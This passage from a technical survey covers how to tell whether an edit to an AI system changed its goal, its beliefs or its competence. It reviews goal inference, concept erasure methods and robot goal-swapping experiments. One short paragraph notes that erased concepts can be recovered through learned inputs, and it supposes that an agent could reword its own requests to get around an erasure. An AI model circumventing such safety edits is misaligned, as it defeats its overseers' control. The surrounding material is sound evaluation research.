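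Another approach is to assume the goal is known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. With some further assumptions, researchers can use the direction of the players' serves to infer how the players think each serve affects their chances. Similarly, if an engineer could be sure that an edit had left the diamond agent's values unchanged, the stored glass would reveal a false belief.

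In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) try to infer a person's goals from their choices even when the person's beliefs are wrong. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers that the robot step left. A learner that assumes the person understands the grid will infer that something valuable is on the left.

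Marklund and Van Roy instead score each short path by the rewards along it plus the value the person expects from its final position:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here s is the robot's position, a is its action, and T is the number of steps. The person's false belief about the grid affects only V. If two paths end in the same place, V cancels out and the choice between them depends only on the rewards. Under two axioms about how the person's preferences fit together, Marklund and Van Roy prove that for any r and V that match the choices between short paths, r ranks whole futures correctly.

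This doesn't solve the diamond agent's problem. The person in the example sees the robot's position correctly and is wrong only about what will happen next, while the mistaken agent is wrong about what it is holding. When choosing between paths with the same ending, the agent would still favour those that pick up glass, so anyone using the method would conclude that it values glass.

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may not be able to tell from its behaviour in one setting what it would do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how well each of two treatments works for its usual patients. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well but give different success rates for these new patients.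 Under one model, the first treatment succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. Under the other, the first succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

If an edited agent does something surprising in a new environment, the cause may be a belief it had before the edit, which an experimenter could easily mistake for an effect of the edit. The experimenter can check by putting an unedited copy in the same environment.

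### Different representations of the same goal

A change in how an agent represents its goal doesn't prove that the goal has changed, so looking inside the agent doesn't necessarily solve these problems. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare goals to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, two reward functions can contain different numbers but express the same preferences.

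The simplest case is a *positive affine change*, which replaces every utility u with au + b, where a is greater than zero. Suppose an agent values a cut diamond at 1, a rough diamond at 0.6 and glass at 0. It prefers a rough diamond to a fifty-fifty chance of a cut diamond or glass, which is worth 0.5. If an edit replaces each value u with 5u + 2, the values become 7, 5 and 2. The gamble is then worth 4.5, so the agent still prefers the rough diamond. Squaring the original values would also preserve the ranking, but the rough diamond would be worth only 0.36 and the gamble still 0.5, so the agent would take the gamble.

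Adding 0.5v changed the stones' scores in this way, and it altered the agent's behaviour only because the threshold stayed the same. If the agent had always picked the highest-scoring stone on a tray, the same edit would not have changed its behaviour. So we can't tell whether an edit preserves a goal without knowing how the rest of the system uses the edited numbers.

*Potential-based reward shaping* is a less obvious example. Engineers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. Abel and Ho imagine a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and also starts to value beating the previous day's time. If the runner doesn't mind getting slower, the best plan is to alternate between slowing down and improving, forever. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that the agent's best behaviour is guaranteed to stay the same if the extra reward for moving from state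 s to state s' has the form

βh(s') − h(s)

where h is any measure of progress and β, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The first step adds βh(s₁) − h(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds β²h(s₂) − βh(s₁). The two terms with h(s₁) cancel, and so on along the path. Over an endless run only −h(s₀) remains. Every plan from the same starting point gets the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

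Rawat and Rust point out that this equivalence can depend on how the world works. Suppose an engineer attaches the average extra reward to each action, so the agent gets a bonus for taking the left road because that road leads towards the vault. If someone then reroutes the road, the agent still gets the bonus for going left, and it may no longer act as it would under the original reward.

An edit to a world model can also be harmless. Abel and Ho mention a driver who leaves bike paths out of a mental map when planning a route. Similarly, a probe might show that an edit had erased a self-driving car's concept of a bike path, but the car would still take the same roads.

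Abel and Ho treat the meaning of a goal as its ranking of ways of behaving. This is narrower than reference, because two agents could rank all their possible behaviours identically while one has a goal about diamonds and the other has a goal about whatever looks like diamonds. So their account can show that a change in the numbers made no practical difference, but it can't determine what the goal was about.

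### Reading beliefs and goals from inside

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how looking inside an agent could help distinguish its goals from its beliefs. Alice has a very strong hand against Bob, who could win only with two particular cards but is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that she will lose. If Alice were a program, one could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this would help only if a variable called "probability of winning" represented that probability.

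In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a research programme for this kind of reading. He argues that researchers need to know the whole proposition a network represents, not just which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal. His long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes. For the mistaken agent, an entry might be "Goal: diamonds in the vault. Judgement (0.9): this is a diamond."

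One of his examples is a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. Suppose it keeps a room ten degrees too warm. Its sensor may be reading low, or someone may have raised the target. The room is equally warm either way, but anyone who opens the case can check the sensor and the target setting separately. A trained network doesn't come with labelled parts like these.

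Researchers have had more success finding the equivalent of the sensor. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on the board game Othello. They used probes on its activations to read which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations for a black piece into those for a white one, the network's moves became better suited to a board with a white piece on that square. This looks like a changed belief in a system that otherwise worked as before.

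Goals are harder to read than the positions of the pieces, because training a probe requires correct labels. Researchers know where the pieces are, but they have no independent record of a network's goals. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals without one. Models that reason in words sometimes state their goals, but these statements can be inaccurate and incomplete.

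A researcher who has read a system's beliefs can infer its goal indirectly, by asking which goal would make sense of its actions. This method uses a principle that Chalmers thinks is part of what beliefs and desires are. Roughly, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The method relies on the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can avoid, but the assumption is fairly modest.

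Externalism is an obstacle to the programme because reading the network alone can't reveal content that depends on its surroundings or history. Chalmers suggests also giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or settling for *narrow content*, which depends only on the system's internal state. For example, a narrow reading might replace "water" with "the clear liquid around here". For the diamond agent, it might mention "the hard, sparkling stones around here". That would help predict what the agent collects but leave open whether its goal was about diamonds.

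### A language model's map of a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used the indirect method to test OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it text grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some open and some mazes, and told it to reach a goal square in as few moves as possible. The model could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time.

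To find out what the model had registered about a grid, the researchers trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network probe identified roughly 70 per cent of squares correctly, and about 76 per cent on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe got only 39 per cent right on those grids, so a single direction for each kind of square wouldn't capture much of the map. The decoded maps usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions, but often missed walls.

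Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. In those cases, the model could have been pursuing the right goal with a wrong belief about where things were.

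The evidence for this is limited. Averaged over the five grid sizes, about 87 per cent of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid explained the model's behaviour better than the decoded map that was supposed to show its beliefs. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid (87 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 61 per cent on the largest), so the model evidently had information that the probe missed. The model also had only four possible moves, so some of its mistakes probably matched the decoded map by luck. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and its goal, but this also gave each move more chances to count as correct.

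The researchers also tested whether the model used the activations they were reading. They copied in activations from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Copying one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once did, if done at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Finding information in one place doesn't show that the network uses it from there, as Lee and colleagues warned about concept directions.

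Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to interpret a mistake. When a key was needed to open a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That could mean that it believed it would need the key, that it had some tendency to pursue keys for their own sake, or that it was following a habit, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

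### Four tests for an edited system

These difficulties suggest four questions to ask after an edit. The table gives the answers one would expect if the edited agent stores glass for different reasons:

| Test | Mistaken belief | New goal | Lost skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which objects does it pursue? | Whatever it takes for diamonds | One recognisable new kind | A mixture with little in common |
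| Does it correct itself when informed? | Yes | No | Yes, if the information replaces the lost skill |
| Is it as good at getting glass as an unedited system sent for glass? | Yes, until informed | Yes | No |
| Do random edits of equal size have the same effect? | No | No | Often |

The *objects* test should include things the agent never encountered in training. A tray of diamonds and glass can't show whether the agent is seeking glass in particular or anything that sparkles, but adding a polished steel ball might. If the agent takes chalk as readily as glass, it has probably lost the ability to tell them apart.

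The *correction* test resembles one that psychologists use on animals. Abel and Ho describe rats that have learned to find water in a maze. If the experimenter moves the water and a rat soon stops going to the old place, that is evidence it was pursuing the water. If it keeps going there, it may only have a habit. An edited agent that ignores a certificate might also be following a habit, or the edit might have damaged its ability to read certificates. The experimenter should therefore check that the agent still responds to other information, such as a notice that a road is closed. If the agent can still read certificates but also ignores those that read "diamond", its goal may be empty.

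If the agent fails to correct itself, that is good evidence about what it will do next, but on a historical theory of reference its goal could still be about diamonds.

The *competence* test should compare the edited system with an unedited one that has been told to pursue the new target. If the unedited system, told to collect glass, finds 90 pieces out of 100 and the edited one finds 88, the edit has redirected the agent's skills without noticeably damaging them. If the edited system finds only 45, some of the change is damage, even if everything it collects is glass. This test doesn't separate a new goal from a false belief, because an agent that mistakes glass for diamonds can be just as good at finding glass.

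The *random edit* test checks whether the content of the edit mattered or only its size. The experimenter adds vectors of the same length in random directions and repeats the other tests. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a dot product with v of about 0.03 in size, so adding 0.5 of it changes the diamond score by about 0.016, compared with 0.5 for the real edit. If the agent still starts collecting glass, the change in its diamond score is unlikely to be the reason. The agent may collect glass when anything disturbs it. The result of one random edit could be a fluke, so the experimenter needs to try many.

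## Erasing a concept

Erasing the direction v gave every stone a score of zero and left the diamond agent with nothing to collect. This worked because the agent's concept depended on one known direction. In a real network, information about a concept is usually spread across many directions, so researchers have had to work out how to remove all of it and check that they have succeeded.

### One direction after another

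*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed *iterative nullspace projection*. A researcher trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the direction the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. The process stops when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label, at which point the concept is *linearly guarded*.

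One test used word vectors for the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. Before the edit, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of editing, its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent, no better than chance. But a small neural network still classified 85.0 per cent of the edited vectors correctly, so they still contained much of the information about gender in a form that linear classifiers can't detect.

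Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used the same procedure to test whether a network needs a concept. They erased grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and counted how often it still produced the right word. The input included that word, so BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time before any erasure. As a control, they removed as many random directions as the erasure had removed.

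| Erased property | Directions removed | Words right after erasure (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named thing | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT was evidently not using it at that layer, though it did rely on parts of speech. The top row is harder to interpret, because the erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing random dimensions was almost as destructive. Without the random-removal control, someone might have blamed the loss of grammatical information for the whole drop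 from 94 to 7 per cent.

### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated rounds with a single formula that changes the activations as little as possible. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, the older method removed 360 dimensions and still didn't finish the job, while LEACE removed 17. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an activation and μ is the average activation. W *whitens* the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and the directions are uncorrelated. P keeps only the part that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula therefore subtracts from x the part of its difference from the average that is correlated with the concept.

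For a yes-or-no concept, this removes only one direction. Let d be the average activation of examples with the concept minus the average of those without it, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula then becomes

r(x) = x − cd, where c = dᵀΣ⁺(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁺d

After this edit, examples with and without the concept have the same average activation. *LEACE* proves that this is exactly the condition under which no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. To see why equal averages are enough, suppose a linear predictor gives each stone a score, and bad scores incur a convex penalty. "Convex" means that the average penalty for several scores is never lower than the penalty for their average. Giving every diamond the diamonds' average score, and every other stone the other stones' average, would therefore do at least as well. Because the predictor is linear,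 these two averages are equal when the groups have the same average activation. So giving every stone the same score would do at least as well as using the predictor.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it is about average penalties. Suppose that after an erasure, three diamonds in every four measure 0.4 on some scale and the fourth measures 0.8, while all other stones measure 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, would give the scale no weight. But a cut-off at 0.45 would correctly sort three quarters of the diamonds and all the other stones. The concept would therefore not be guarded by the definition in *Null It Out*, which counts correct answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can rank one group above the other more often than not even when their averages are equal.

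The guarantee also covers only the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted that gender could be unreadable across all professions combined but still readable among nurses.

### A perfect erasure that leaves a goal

Even when erasure removes all information about a concept, a goal that depends on the concept may not become empty. Suppose a researcher uses LEACE to erase "diamond" from the four stones, counting the rough diamond as a diamond. As before, the difference between the two groups' averages is pure hardness, (1, 0), so the formula sets every stone's hardness to the overall average of 0.5. The cut diamond and the glass are now at (0.5, 1), and the rough diamond and the chalk are at (0.5, 0), so no classifier of any kind can separate the diamonds from the rest.

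But the agent still computes 0.8 × hardness + 0.6 × sparkle. The cut diamond and the glass now score 1.0, and the other two score 0.4. The agent's threshold is 0.9, so it collects the cut diamond and the glass, and will collect anything else that sparkles enough. After projecting out v, no stone could meet the goal because every score was zero. LEACE instead left every stone with average hardness, which happened to be enough to put sparkling stones over the threshold. If the threshold had been 1.1, the agent would have collected nothing.

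The same edit can therefore make one agent's goal refer to something else and leave another's referring to nothing, depending on what a later stage does with an average value. The guarantee doesn't cover this, so someone has to measure the behaviour.

*LEACE* found that the effect of erasing a concept depended on how much the task needed it. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Erasing parts of speech from language models did much more damage. The researchers edited every layer in order, refitting the formula each time because editing one layer changes the input to the next. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method that ignores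 correlations between directions raised the loss to 3.24, so using that method alone would have overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

### Staying among realistic activations

LEACE leaves behind information about the concept that a nonlinear classifier can still detect. Removing that information too is difficult because a large edit can damage other concepts. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, suggest that this damage happens because an unrestricted edit can push an activation out of the *manifold*, the thin region of activation space that holds the activations real inputs produce.

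Their method trains a small neural network to detect the concept and finds the direction in which changing an activation would most affect the detector's output. It keeps only the part of that direction along which the nearest activations from real inputs vary, then moves the activation a short way along what remains. After every eight rounds, it trains a new detector to find whatever the old one missed. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a second formula that makes the spread of the two groups more alike.

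Avitan and colleagues tested 119 combinations of model and concept. In 39 of them, they erased sycophancy, gender or safety from one of 13 language models, and in the other 80 they erased facial attributes from an image model. They limited how much each method could damage a second concept, such as profession when erasing gender. With a limit of three percentage points on the text tasks, a nonlinear probe could still predict the erased concept 18.6 points better than guessing after LEACE. After MANCE++, the probe did no better than guessing on average in the 37 of 39 tasks where the method stayed within the limit. Without the manifold restriction, the probe did 9.8 points better than guessing and the method stayed within the limit in only 30 tasks, so the restriction seems to account for much of MANCE++'s advantage over LEACE.

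This is the best published result on nonlinear erasure, but it was measured with one kind of probe, and Avitan and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can guarantee this without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store a concept in something like encrypted form. The *MANCE* results also measure only what probes can read from the edited activations, so they don't show how a model would act on them.

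### Asking a language model about an erased concept

A language model starts by looking up a vector for each word or piece of a word in a table called the *embedding matrix*. Most methods that erase knowledge permanently edit later layers and leave this table alone. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, edited the table too. Their method, EMBER, breaks each word's vector e into a sum of features shared with other words, finds the features that belong mainly to the target concept, and subtracts them:

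e' = e − δ Σ yᵢzᵢ

Each zᵢ is one of those features, yᵢ is the amount of it in the word, and δ sets the strength of the edit. When the target is Harry Potter, the edit should remove from "Harry" what it shares with "Hogwarts" and keep the rest.

The study erased 18 concepts, one at a time, from two models and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. One editing method that left the table unchanged reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on open questions about the erased concept from 67.1 to 10.7 per cent. The model still chose the right answer from four options 43.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so it could recognise more answers than it could produce. Adding EMBER lowered accuracy to 6.7 per cent on open questions and 29.1 per cent on multiple-choice questions.

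Individual replies show something close to each of the four outcomes for a goal. After the researchers erased Harry Potter from Google's Gemma, the model still answered correctly about Prince Harry, so that subject was *kept*. Asked for the main character in Harry Potter, it requested more context, as if the name were *empty*. After they erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model responded to a request to define romance with a coherent answer about a style of music. The original model had described an emotion, so the word had been *retargeted*. Asked for a romantic film, the edited model started sensibly and then fell into a repetitive loop, which looks like *lost competence*. The researchers picked these replies as illustrations, so the replies show that each outcome happens but not how often.

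### Asking an image generator

Image generators are a simpler case, because the prompt describes what the picture should contain and anyone can check whether the picture matches. A generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt.

A prompt differs from a standing goal because someone outside the model supplies it for a single picture, and the generator doesn't choose between ways of fulfilling it or find out whether it succeeded. The pictures can show how the generator responds to a description after an edit, but not whether a system's existing goal about cats would still be about cats.

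Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench with over 100 concepts. For each concept they erased, they also tested synonyms or subtypes, which should disappear with it, and similar things that should survive. They wrote more than ten prompts per concept, generated ten images for each, and used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to check whether the requested thing appeared. These are the average percentages for ten kinds of animal:

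| Erasure method | Erased concept | Synonyms and subtypes | Lookalikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

A perfect method would have zeros in the first two columns and leave the third unchanged. The methods that erased the target best also did more damage to its lookalikes than UCE, the weakest eraser. When Receler erased cats, CLIP recognised a tiger in only 27 per cent of the pictures that should have shown one, down from 100, although hot-air balloons and houses were unaffected. AdvUnlearn reduced "cat" to 19 per cent but left "kitten" at 87. When Amara and colleagues set an erasure method to preserve tigers and panthers, those animals survived somewhat better, but cats started to reappear.

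In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared six erasure methods on more specific descriptions. Their benchmark, SEE, covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. Each prompt names an object and can add a size, a colour, a material or any combination of these, with three options for each. This gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 for each model.

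Averaged over the erased concepts and their more specific versions, the share of images in which CLIP detected the requested object fell from 93 per cent to between 23 and 34. For concepts the edit should have left alone, it fell from 92 per cent to between 53 and 67. The damage was greatest for concepts close to the target. For example, after an edit erased "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair. The damage looks more contained in EraseBench's results for balloons and houses, but these are only two objects, and neither is closely related to any animal.

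Erasing a whole category hardly affected the model's ability to draw its members. In seven of the 11 categories, including vehicles, animals and food, requests for particular members still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with all six methods. For vehicles, the success rate fell from 95.7 per cent to between 91.6 and 95.4 per cent, depending on the method. A model that can still draw cars, buses and bicycles can draw nearly everything that "vehicle" applied to. An agent whose goal was stored as "find vehicles" might lose that goal after such an edit, while an agent with a list of particular vehicles to find would carry on as before.

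Erasing a concept can also make its attributes more likely to shift to another object. Saha and colleagues requested images of two objects and gave the erased one an attribute, as in "a wooden bench and a bird". The second object wrongly took on the attribute in 35 per cent of images before the edit and in 52 to 61 per cent afterwards, with some birds made of wood. If an edit affected a standing goal in the same way, an agent sent to collect large diamonds might start collecting other large stones. But the experiment shows only that an attribute can shift between objects within a single image.

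### Emptied, replaced or kept under another description

If an image generator no longer draws cats after an edit, its pictures alone don't reveal what the edit did to the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a generator also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters. They distinguish between edits that steer the prompt away from the concept and edits that make the model less able to draw it at all.

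Some methods erase a concept by deliberately replacing it. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) write in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that the usual approach has been to map the unwanted concept to a fixed substitute, such as a neutral concept or an empty prompt. They found that choosing a suitable substitute for each concept did less damage to the model's other concepts. Such an edit changes what the model draws when prompted with the word "cat", but the model may still be able to draw cats.

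Lu and colleagues tested in several ways whether the edited models could still draw the erased concept. In one test, they searched for an artificial input, with no equivalent in ordinary words, that would make the edited model draw it. In another, the original model began a picture and the edited one finished it. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier detected the concept. For the third column, the original model did the first 10 of 50 steps. The last column shows how well the edited models could still draw unrelated things.

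| Erasure method | Concept's name | Input found by search | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

After erasure with UCE or ESD-x, the model no longer drew the concept when given its name, but it still could when given another description. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make pictures of the concept less likely, removed much more of the concept. It also made the model much worse at drawing unrelated things, so some of the apparent removal may be a general loss of drawing ability.

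The methods also differed in what the edited models drew instead of the erased concept. After gradient ascent, the model often drew one consistent alternative, which looks like replacement by a neighbouring concept. After ESD-x, the pictures varied, as one might expect from an emptied prompt, but the search could still recover the concept. An edit can therefore empty a word of its meaning without removing the concept from the model.

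Newer tests have revealed more ways to recover erased concepts. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, M-ErasureBench, in which many methods that block text prompts fail when testers supply learned vectors or work backwards from an existing image.

In the search test, the researchers' algorithm had a target for what the picture should contain and kept trying inputs until the model drew it. An agent that stored its goal somewhere the edit didn't reach, and could reword its own requests, might get around an erasure in the same way. An image generator can't show whether an agent would do this. It also can't be used for the correction test, because it gets no feedback when it draws the wrong thing. Experiments that zero out the goal word in a robot's instructions come closer to testing an agent, since the robot has to act over many steps.

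### Networks that rebuild what they lost

A standing goal also differs from a prompt because the system may keep learning after the edit. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by the strength of their response to place names, deleted the top half, and retrained the models on the same task.

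In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the overall labelling score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. After two passes through the training data, it had risen to 0.915. Neurons that responded strongly to place names, previously most common in the last layer, were now most common two layers earlier. Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to related words. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also began responding to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

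The evidence that the recovery was specific to place names is weaker. In another model, DistilGPT2, deleting the place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number of neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Both versions eventually recovered fully. Deleting half of a network's neurons removes much more than one concept, and the retraining used labels that marked which words were places. The experiment mainly shows that a network can quickly relearn a concept when its task still requires it.

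Suslik and colleagues tested relearning with less help, training edited models on a few paragraphs about the erased concept. One earlier method, RMU, had reduced Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 84 to 23 per cent, about the level of guessing. After the extra training, accuracy rose back to 70 per cent. It rose to only 47 per cent when the researchers had also edited the embedding matrix, and to 35 per cent with their most resistant combination of edits. If the model had learned its answers entirely from the new paragraphs, it should have mattered little which edits had been made. Some of the recovery therefore probably came from knowledge that RMU had hidden but not removed.

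A network may even compensate without any retraining. *LEACE* reports that erasing parts of speech from a single layer of BERT had only a mild effect on its predictions when that layer was one of the first seven or so, and the largest effect when it was layer 11. The early layers may not use parts of speech, or later layers could have worked them out again from the words themselves, since the edit removes only what a linear classifier can read. So if erasing a concept from one layer changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't need the concept.

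If an agent keeps learning after a concept is erased, the concept it relearns depends on what it learns from. If the diamond agent's owner retrained it with a gemmologist's labels, the training would push it to rebuild a concept that covers diamonds, perhaps including the rough ones it used to miss. But after the LEACE edit, the agent fills its vault with cut diamonds and glass. If it treated everything in the vault as an example of success, it would learn a concept that covers both.

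## Inserting or swapping the concept a goal is about

An editor can write in a replacement concept directly instead of erasing the old one and leaving the network to relearn it. The result is easiest to judge in a system that acts, such as a robot that has to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere. An observer can see whether the edit has given the robot a new target or only made it clumsy.

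### Swapping one word of an instruction

π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. A network called PaliGemma processes the images and words in 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. A second network, the *action expert*, reads from those layers and works out the arm's movements. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, tried to change the robot's target while leaving the text of its instruction alone.

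Perales Valdes and Garg worked in LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, with a version of π0.5 trained on those tasks. One scene has two black bowls, one on a stove and one on a wooden cabinet, and the instruction is to put the bowl from the stove on a plate. Without any instruction, the robot still succeeded in 61 of 100 runs across the ten bowl tasks, presumably because it had learned what usually happens in each scene. They therefore used only scenes where it succeeded at most three times in ten without an instruction.

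Their main method was a *feature swap*. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at the word "stove" into features. They set the 16 features most specific to "stove" to zero, and set the 16 most specific to "wooden cabinet" to their usual values for those words. Then they converted the change in features back into a change in activations:

x' = x + Dec(z') − Dec(z)

Here x is the original activation, z and z' are its features before and after the swap, and Dec is the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds an activation from features. Adding only the difference preserves whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They repeated the edit every time the model chose its next movements.

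With this edit at layer 0, the robot fetched the bowl from the cabinet and put it on the plate in all 20 runs. The table shows how many times out of 20 the robot completed the new task in each of the six scenes. In the last four scenes, it had to put a grocery item in a basket.

| Target in the text → new target | 16 features per word | All eligible features, up to 64 | Random features (three sets) |
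| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stove → cabinet | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Cabinet → stove | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Soup → dressing | 20 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Cream cheese → soup | 19 | 0 | 5–14 |
| Ketchup → barbecue sauce | 20 | 10 | 0–1 |
| Butter → tomato sauce | 16 | 19 | 3–4 |

The random control zeroed the old word's features and activated randomly chosen features instead of the new word's. In the cream cheese scene, random features also sent the robot to the soup fairly often, so the 19 successes there are weaker evidence. Another control zeroed the old word's features and added nothing. In the five scenes where the 16-feature swap worked at least 16 times, this control sent the robot to the new target at most once in 20 runs. So the robot didn't switch bowls just because it had lost track of which one the instruction meant.

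"Up to 20 of 20" describes the best setting in each scene, and no single setting was best everywhere. Using more features made the swap from soup to dressing fail but made the one from cabinet to stove work. Perales Valdes and Garg also chose the features whose values differed most between the two instructions. With 16 of those at layer 0, the swap worked at most twice in 20 runs in any scene. In the grocery scenes, a second type of autoencoder, which arranges its features in nested groups, did about as well with random features as with word-specific ones. Its random edits at layer 0 were typically 16 to 54 times as large as the change from one real word to the other, so their size alone may have redirected the robot.

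Across all these swaps, when the robot failed to complete the new task, it still completed its original one in 89 per cent of runs.

A simpler edit worked about as well. Perales Valdes and Garg averaged the difference between the activations for the two goal words over 256 camera frames, then added that fixed vector to the original word's activations. In the two bowl scenes, this redirected the robot in 5 to 9 of 10 runs, or 8 to 10 when they doubled the vector. Random vectors of the same length never did. The redirection therefore doesn't require a sparse autoencoder, although the feature swap works without first running the new instruction in the scene.

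### A misread instruction or a new goal

The best swaps retargeted the robot by three of the four tests for a changed goal. The robot pursued one recognisable object. It completed the new task about as often as an unedited robot given the other instruction, which succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 runs. In most scenes, random edits rarely had the same effect. But pursuing one recognisable object is a fairly weak test here, because every new target belonged to a task the robot could already do.

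Nobody ran the remaining test, which is whether the robot corrects itself when informed, so the evidence does not rule out that the edit just gave the robot a false belief about its instruction. Someone who misreads a smudged note and fetches the wrong bowl still has the goal of following the note. Similarly, training may have given π0.5 a tendency to carry out instructions, and the swap may have changed only which instruction it was carrying out. The swap doesn't change the weights, where that tendency is stored. If the researchers switched the edit off halfway through a run, the network would process "stove" normally at its next step.

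π0.5 would be a poor subject for a test that adds a sentence such as "The bowl you need is not on the cabinet" to the instruction. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) told it not to do a task, and it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

The distinction also affects what the goal refers to. The person who wrote "stove" meant the stove, and editing the network doesn't change that. If the robot's goal gets its reference from the instruction, the goal is still about the bowl on the stove, and fetching the other bowl is an error. If the goal is whatever the network's internal state makes the robot pursue, the edit gave the robot a new goal.

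### How deep an edit can go

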